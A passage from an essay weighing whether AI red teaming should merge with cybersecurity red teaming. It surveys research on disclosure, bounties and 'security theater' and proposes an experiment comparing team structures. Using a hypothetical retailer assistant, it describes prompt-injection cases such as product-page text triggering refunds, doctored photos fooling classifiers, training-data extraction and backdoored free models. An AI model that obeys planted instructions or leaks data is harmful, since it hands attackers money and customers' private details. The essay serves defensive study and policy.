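Sinha and colleagues also describe a worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on AI red teaming while the technology is changing quickly. For example, a security manager used to counting confirmed exploits might dismiss an attack that works 9% of the time. *Why Generative AI Requires a New Security Testing Strategy*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that red teaming as security professionals understand it isn't adequate for AI, which needs more kinds of tests and skills. This is a good reason to change security red teaming, but a company could make those changes within its existing team.

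The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bounties, legal protection and coordination centers all come from conventional security, so the dispute is mostly about whether to extend existing institutions or build parallel ones.

### Harms without an attacker

A better argument against a complete merger is that many AI failures involve no attacker. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Air Canada was held liable for a false claim by its customer-support chatbot, and describes a hypothetical user with a history of eating disorders who asks a model for dieting advice. A team that starts by asking who the adversary is could easily overlook both problems.

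These failures make up much of the public record. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 320 incidents involving AI companies and found that most concerned content safety, while companies' disclosure policies and academic research concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. The incidents came from a public database that relies on journalists, users and researchers, so it may underrepresent break-ins, which companies can often keep quiet.

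Testers of harmful content also have to decide what is harmful. Nearly everyone agrees that something went wrong if an attacker obtains a customer's address, but people disagree about where hate speech begins. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) surveyed 104 papers and found that 69 dealt only with risks of this disputed kind, while 19 dealt only with risks that nearly everyone would condemn, such as leaks of private data.

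Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft compare AI red teaming with early content moderation on social media. Platforms first relied on their own engineers and other employees, who often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. A security team drawn from a similar group could make the same mistake, even if it is good at finding flaws.

The work can also hurt the people who do it. Testers may have to imagine how a harasser or trafficker thinks, then read what the model produces. Gillespie and colleagues warn of "moral injury", distress from acting against one's own ethical code. They also doubt that an event was safe just because nobody used the on-call therapists, since stigma can keep people from seeking help. Their essay draws mainly on parallels with other jobs, because there was little direct research on red teamers.

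Sinha and colleagues address some of this. They recommend limiting testers' exposure to disturbing material, offering recovery services, and consulting psychologists or sociologists when an exercise covers such harms. These steps would help, but they don't settle who decides which outputs are acceptable, and the retailer's security manager shouldn't make that decision alone.

### Red teaming at two levels

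In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) also want AI testers to learn from security, but they consider security's idea of red teaming too narrow. They point out that the original military exercises challenged a plan's assumptions as well as its defenses, and they propose red teaming at two levels.

Micro-level red teaming tests the model to find the limits of what it can do, unusual inputs that reveal unexpected behavior, and risks that could appear in use. Macro-level red teaming examines the whole system from inception to retirement, in seven stages much like those of NVIDIA's framework. At inception, testers ask whether the problem needs AI; for example, whether a clerk could handle refunds instead of the retailer's assistant.

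The model testers and the system team should share what they learn. If the testers find that planted text often misleads the assistant, the system team should reconsider the assistant's refund authority. The testers should start testing instructions hidden in video if the system team tells them that suppliers will soon be able to upload videos.

The proposal covers problems that a late security test would miss, but it is so broad that almost any criticism of a product could count as red teaming. Lawyers, managers and ethicists can all take part. A buyer would then learn little from hearing that a product had been red-teamed. It may be clearer to call the work done at inception a design review and keep "red team" for people who imitate an adversary.

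Majumdar and colleagues also admit that security practices may not transfer well to AI, because models behave probabilistically and interact with society in complicated ways. This is a substantial concession, since their own recommendations include threat modeling and disclosure, which are security methods.

### Flaws that nobody can patch

The difficulty of patching AI models is not a good reason to treat AI separately, because security does not depend on patches. A programmer can often fix a software vulnerability with a small change to the code. No known change to a model reliably stops prompt injection, and after more than a decade of work, researchers have made little progress against altered images that fool classifiers.

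Sinha and colleagues answer by citing two security flaws that have persisted for years. The first, Spectre, affects processors that save time by guessing which instructions a program will need and running them early. After a wrong guess, the processor discards the result but leaves traces that a malicious program can use to read secrets. The second is in the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to announce which internet addresses they can reach. The basic protocol doesn't check these announcements, so one network can claim another's addresses and receive traffic meant for that network.

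Nobody can remove Spectre from all the chips already in use, and too much of the internet depends on BGP to replace it. Engineers therefore block known attacks, make new ones harder to carry out and add other layers of protection.

These examples show that security can handle a flaw without a complete repair, but its methods may not work as well on a model. A Spectre attacker needs to run code on the victim's processor, and someone who abuses BGP needs access to a network whose announcements others accept, whereas a dishonest customer needs only a chat window to attack a model. Making models harder to attack has also worked poorly so far, since adaptive attackers got past most of the published defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested.

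The comparison works better for the system around the model. If the refund tool checks the order and the manager's approval, the retailer can tolerate a model that someone will eventually fool. Sinha and colleagues also recommend designs that don't need a perfectly secure model. They add that AI, unlike internet routing, doesn't yet depend on insecure designs, so developers still have a chance to standardize on better ones. That chance shrinks as more companies give agents broad permissions.

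This approach can't prevent harm that comes directly from an assistant's output. Dangerous medical advice, for example, reaches the customer without going through a separate tool, as a refund would.

### Classes of flaw and particular instances

Sinha and colleagues suggest reporting unpatchable AI flaws the way the security field already reports software flaws, with separate records for types of flaw and individual instances. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake, such as SQL injection. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives an identifier to a particular flaw in a particular product. A company can close a CVE entry even though programmers will keep making that type of mistake.

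The same division would work for many findings at the retailer.

| Class, which stays open | Instance, which the retailer can close | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text in a product page triggers a refund | The refund tool requires approval from the staff system |
| Evasion | An altered photo makes an intact kettle look broken | A clerk inspects the kettle before paying |
| Training data extraction | A certain message gets the assistant to repeat an old complaint | The retailer removes customers' details and retrains the model |

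Without this division, a developer could dismiss every report of prompt injection as a known problem, or a tester could file 500 wordings of one attack as 500 vulnerabilities. But it isn't always clear whether two prompts are separate instances, because they may exploit the same tendency in a model, yet a new version of the model may respond to only one of them. Counting missing controls, such as the refund tool's approval check, would usually be more useful than counting prompts.

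NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for assigning CVE identifiers to flaws in the software around a model. This suits most prompt injection, because developers can fix that software. An identifier for a model would still help if an attacker had planted a backdoor in a free model, because users would need to know which file to delete.

### Disclosing an AI flaw in 2026

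People who find an AI flaw still face confusing reporting channels. Piao and colleagues examined the policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no way to report a vulnerability and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Companies were more likely to accept reports of flaws that resembled conventional break-ins. Model extraction was in scope 90% of the time and prompt injection 71%, compared with 45% for harmful output, 27% for jailbreaking and 17% for hallucination (false statements by a model).

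Rewards have grown for findings that do qualify. OpenAI raised its top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses, for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026). It also assigns CVE identifiers to technical vulnerabilities in its products that could compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability (OpenAI, 2025).

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organizations and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Most asked for the model's name but not for other details developers need, such as its version and whether the reporter used it through a website or another company's product.

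They built a single form that can send a report to several developers, coordinators and databases. It accepts reports of flaws whether or not an attacker is involved, and asks different questions depending on the type of flaw. CERT, MITRE and several AI companies helped develop it. The form is a sensible compromise between merger and separation because it connects existing channels instead of replacing them, but it can't make recipients fix the flaws.

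Disclosure rules also depend on whether a flaw can be fixed. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, promises developers advance warning of security vulnerabilities. To qualify, a flaw must be widely agreed to be undesirable, give malicious people meaningful help and have a feasible technical fix. Transluce classifies most other problems with a model's behavior as "behavioral flaws". Sinha and colleagues suggest longer delays before publication for flaws that nobody can patch. A delay gives companies time to add other protections, but if no repair is coming, someone has to set a publication date or users may never hear about the problem.

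Some software makers also face legal deadlines for reporting flaws. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), reporting duties under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act began on September 11, 2026. Manufacturers selling in the EU must be able to send an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report on a 14-day deadline. Because the first deadline is so short, a company with separate AI and security teams needs to decide in advance who will identify reportable flaws.

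### The charge of security theater

Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming comes close to "security theater" when companies or regulators present it as an answer to every AI risk. They studied six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. All six found problematic behavior, but none led the developer to withhold the model, and only half resulted in public examples of harmful output. It was often hard to tell whether the developers had fixed the problems.

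The releases alone don't prove that the exercises were theater, since a developer can repair a model and then release it. Red teaming also revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The lack of public detail is more damaging, because outsiders can't tell a serious test from a token one. The study relied on what companies had published, so some may have done more in private.

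How companies organized the tests also affected the results. Crowdworkers usually had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Internal teams may hesitate to recommend blocking their employer's product, and outsiders who make that recommendation usually can't enforce it.

Feffer, Sinha and Heidari, three of the researchers who made this criticism, later helped write the argument for merging. Security's rules of engagement would address part of the problem by requiring testers to state their goals and limits. But conventional red teaming can be theater too. One person whom Ren and colleagues interviewed said a boss had hinted that the defenders should win. The retailer would get more protection from a requirement to publish what the testers left out, and from giving someone outside the product team the power to delay the launch.

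### A comparison that could settle the dispute

Nobody seems to have tested whether merged teams find more than separate ones with the same resources. A fair experiment would randomly assign teams of security and AI specialists to one of three arrangements: working together from the start, working separately and submitting separate reports, or working separately but exchanging findings every day. Without the third arrangement, researchers couldn't tell whether merged teams did better because they were merged or only because their specialists shared findings.

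All the groups would need the same number of people and hours, and the same tools and access. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier exercises by participants' expertise, the number of people and whether they worked alone or in teams, all of which could distort a comparison. The groups should also get the same instructions. Feffer and colleagues note that specific instructions can steer testers toward certain problems, and that vague ones can produce findings with little relevance to real use.

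Each team would examine a copy of a realistic product, such as the retailer's assistant, with known flaws planted in the software, the model and the connections between them. The product should also have failures that can happen without an attacker, such as giving customers the wrong returns period. Judges who don't know how a team was organized would check its findings, and other testers would attack the repaired product a few months later.

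The experiment would be expensive because each team counts as only one observation. Suppose merged teams find a certain attack chain 60% of the time and separate teams find it 30% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 40 teams in each group. With four people per team and three groups, that is 480 specialists. Researchers could use fewer if each team tested several products, but the teams would learn from one product to the next.

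If merged teams found more attack chains than separate teams without missing more of the other flaws, the case for merging would be strong. If separate teams did as well when they exchanged findings, a company could keep its current departments and require regular meetings. Merged teams might also find more attacks but overlook failures that involve no attacker, such as a retailer's model stating the wrong returns period. The retailer should then keep a separate group for those failures. Testing cannot establish whose values a model should follow, so that group would need members from outside security whatever the results.
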